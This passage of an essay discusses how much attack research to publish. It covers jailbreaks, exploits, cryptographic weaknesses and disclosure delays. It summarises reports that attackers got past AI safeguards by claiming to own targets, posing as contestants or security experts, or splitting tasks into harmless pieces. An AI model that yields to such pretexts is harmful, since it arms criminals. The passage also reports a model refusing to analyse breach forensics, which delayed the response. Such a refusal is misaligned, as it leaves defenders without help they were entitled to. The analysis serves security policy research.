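Cisco Talos' *Keep going bro, you've got this* draws on prompt logs and other files that attackers accidentally exposed. The researchers found no sophisticated jailbreaks. Attackers mostly claimed to own the system they were attacking or to be taking part in a hacking competition, and some split a task into harmless-looking pieces. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes state-linked hackers who simply told a model to act as a security expert.

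Cisco Talos concluded that safeguards gave little protection, whereas Hughes and colleagues concluded that they created real friction. Both could be right. The forum posts Hughes and colleagues studied run only to late 2025 and include many beginners who wanted a chatbot to do something openly criminal. The people in the Talos logs were already using coding agents, often for work that looks just like legitimate security testing. Both sources are incomplete, since successful criminals may not post about their methods and careful ones don't leave their logs where others can find them.

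Attackers make much more use of public research on software flaws. According to Cisco Talos, one French-speaking attacker, probably not an expert programmer, used AI to gather published research on a severe flaw and expand public demonstration code into a tool for stealing passwords and keys. Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) reports that this person scanned 9,180 servers and took data from 54 systems. The tool was full of mistakes but worked well enough. The attacker started with public code as well as text, so the case doesn't show how useful the text would have been alone.

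Google Threat Intelligence Group also saw the hacking group APT45 send thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known flaws and check public exploits. Other attackers experimented with giving an AI model a collection of more than 85,000 flaws reported between 2010 and 2016 to help it spot new ones. The people who reported those flaws could not have expected this use. The experiment is a reason to doubt that a publication stops helping attackers once everyone has installed the patch.

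Jailbreak papers probably add few attackers at the moment, because an ordinary lie often works. They could add more if developers learn to stop such lies from working. Hughes and colleagues say that the criminal underground rarely invents new kinds of attack and leaves that to academics, companies and governments. If criminals ever need a sophisticated jailbreak, they will probably take it from a paper.

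### Testing the two opposite conclusions

The argument for releasing everything begins with the claim that withholding code no longer stops attackers. This is close to true for simple jailbreaks, because the attacks that *Jailbreak Foundry* rebuilt from text alone worked nearly as well as the originals. It is less true for elaborate jailbreaks and most other machine learning research, and in virology code was never the main obstacle.

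The argument also requires that defenders lose something important when researchers withhold the code. But where attackers can have an agent rebuild it, defenders usually can too. The main exception is checking results, which requires an exact copy of the original code. That is a good reason to give reviewers the code, but it doesn't require giving it to everyone.

Even if both claims were true, they would justify only releasing the code of an attack whose method is already public, not publishing a method that nobody else has.

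People who want to withhold more say that a published description is now enough to carry out an attack. This is true of many jailbreaks and, judging by the cohttp case, of software flaws of a familiar type. It is not true of the H5N1 papers, at least for beginners. Nobody outside a small group can tell whether it is true of the December finding, but if that attack costs millions of dollars to run, most people could not afford it.

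Anyone who withholds the text also has to show that doing so would keep the attack from people who would use it. The evidence for this is mixed. Other people soon matched Google's circuits, but experts had missed the weakness in HAWK for two years. The attackers whose logs became public had little use for academic jailbreaks, though several were eager for software exploits.

The last requirement is that defenders can learn what they need in some other way. A company that hosts a model or the maintainers of a library can get a private report. But thousands of organisations that have to replace their cryptography cannot all keep a secret, and the developer of an open-weight model does not know many of the people who run it.

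The case for withholding more is therefore strong for a fairly small group of attacks, such as a reliable new way to get serious weapons help from a capable open-weight model, but weak for an attack that makes an app mistake a fern for a cactus. The case for full release is strongest when defenders can act on the details or when nobody can yet use the attack. The fact that AI agents can easily write the code does not justify withholding more or releasing everything for attack research as a whole.

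### Choosing how much to release

Full release lets the most people check a result and work on a fix. The main objection is that it also gives everyone the means to attack at the same time. That mattered little for HAWK, but when a flaw is in a system people use every day, publishing everything before the developer knows about it is hard to defend.

Publishing the text without the code used to be a sensible compromise, but it now mostly stops people who lack a good agent, including students and small security teams. Withholding the code still weakens some elaborate attacks, so delaying its release for a few weeks while a developer works on a fix can be useful.

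A delay gives the developer time to respond, but other people may find the attack while users don't know about it. A shorter delay reduces this risk. The researcher also has to tell every affected developer, which is harder for jailbreaks than for most software flaws because one attack can work on many models. In *Jailbreak Foundry*, 20 of the 30 attacks worked at least half the time on six or more of the ten models tested. A researcher who holds back a prompt because it still works at the deadline should set a date for testing it again.

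The biggest problem with managed access is that a committee may trust a famous university more than an unknown researcher with a better idea. Having to explain refusals, as IBBIS does, makes this less likely. Managed access is still a poor fit for jailbreaks short enough to pass on in a sentence.

A proof that withholds the attack still reveals that a solution exists, which is itself useful information. The proof can also contain errors, as Google's did. But an announcement without a proof attracts much the same attention, and readers can't tell whether it is true. Researchers who choose to announce a secret attack should therefore usually offer a proof. For jailbreaks, the closest equivalent may be a confidential test by outsiders, like the one USENIX runs.

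Secrecy keeps the attack from honest people who could fix it, and gives whoever holds it an advantage. The best argument for secrecy is that people can end it later but cannot undo a release. That is a good argument if the harm could be catastrophic and there is no fix. But the secrecy also has to work, and Bostrom points out that military research also produces information that enemies can steal or copy. If a country can keep secrets only about one generation ahead of its rivals, hurrying to the next generation may just speed up both sides. The same could happen when AI companies search for attacks they intend to keep secret. The companies would answer that their rivals are searching too.

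### Who bears the cost of withholding

Independent researchers lose the most from restrictions. A well-known company can withhold an attack and still expect people to believe it has one, but an unknown researcher usually has to show the work, and may need the publication to get a job or a grant. Large companies can also use their unpublished findings to protect their products, while everyone else has to wait.

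Restrictions on AI models add to this problem, because a researcher who cannot read the attack or get a model to help rediscover it has very little to work with. Madhavapeddy could not use the strongest available model to study a flaw in his own library. Cisco Talos' *The story behind the intelligence* describes a "safety penalty" for defenders, citing a July 2026 breach at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The company's main cloud model refused to analyse the forensic data, which delayed the response.

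The unilateralist's curse seems to support leaving decisions to fewer people, since each additional person who can release findings alone makes a mistaken release more likely. But in December, two companies and at least two governments held the findings, and holding them does not make an organization a good judge of whether to release them. The companies sell the models that found the attacks, and the NSA has conflicting interests of its own. Even if they all act in good faith, they may share blind spots.

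Shevlane and Dafoe note that openness also lets outsiders see what research the laboratories are doing, which they need to know to hold the laboratories to account. Widespread secrecy would weaken that check just as the laboratories' discoveries became more dangerous.

Bostrom and colleagues consider giving a vote to people affected by a decision, even if those people could not carry out the action themselves. For attack research, a panel could include the maintainer of a small library, a hospital's security manager or an independent cryptographer. The panel would have to be small because its members would need to see enough of the attack to judge it. But they would be more likely than the finders to notice when a delay was leaving people unprotected, or when a proposed release would come before anyone could install the fix.
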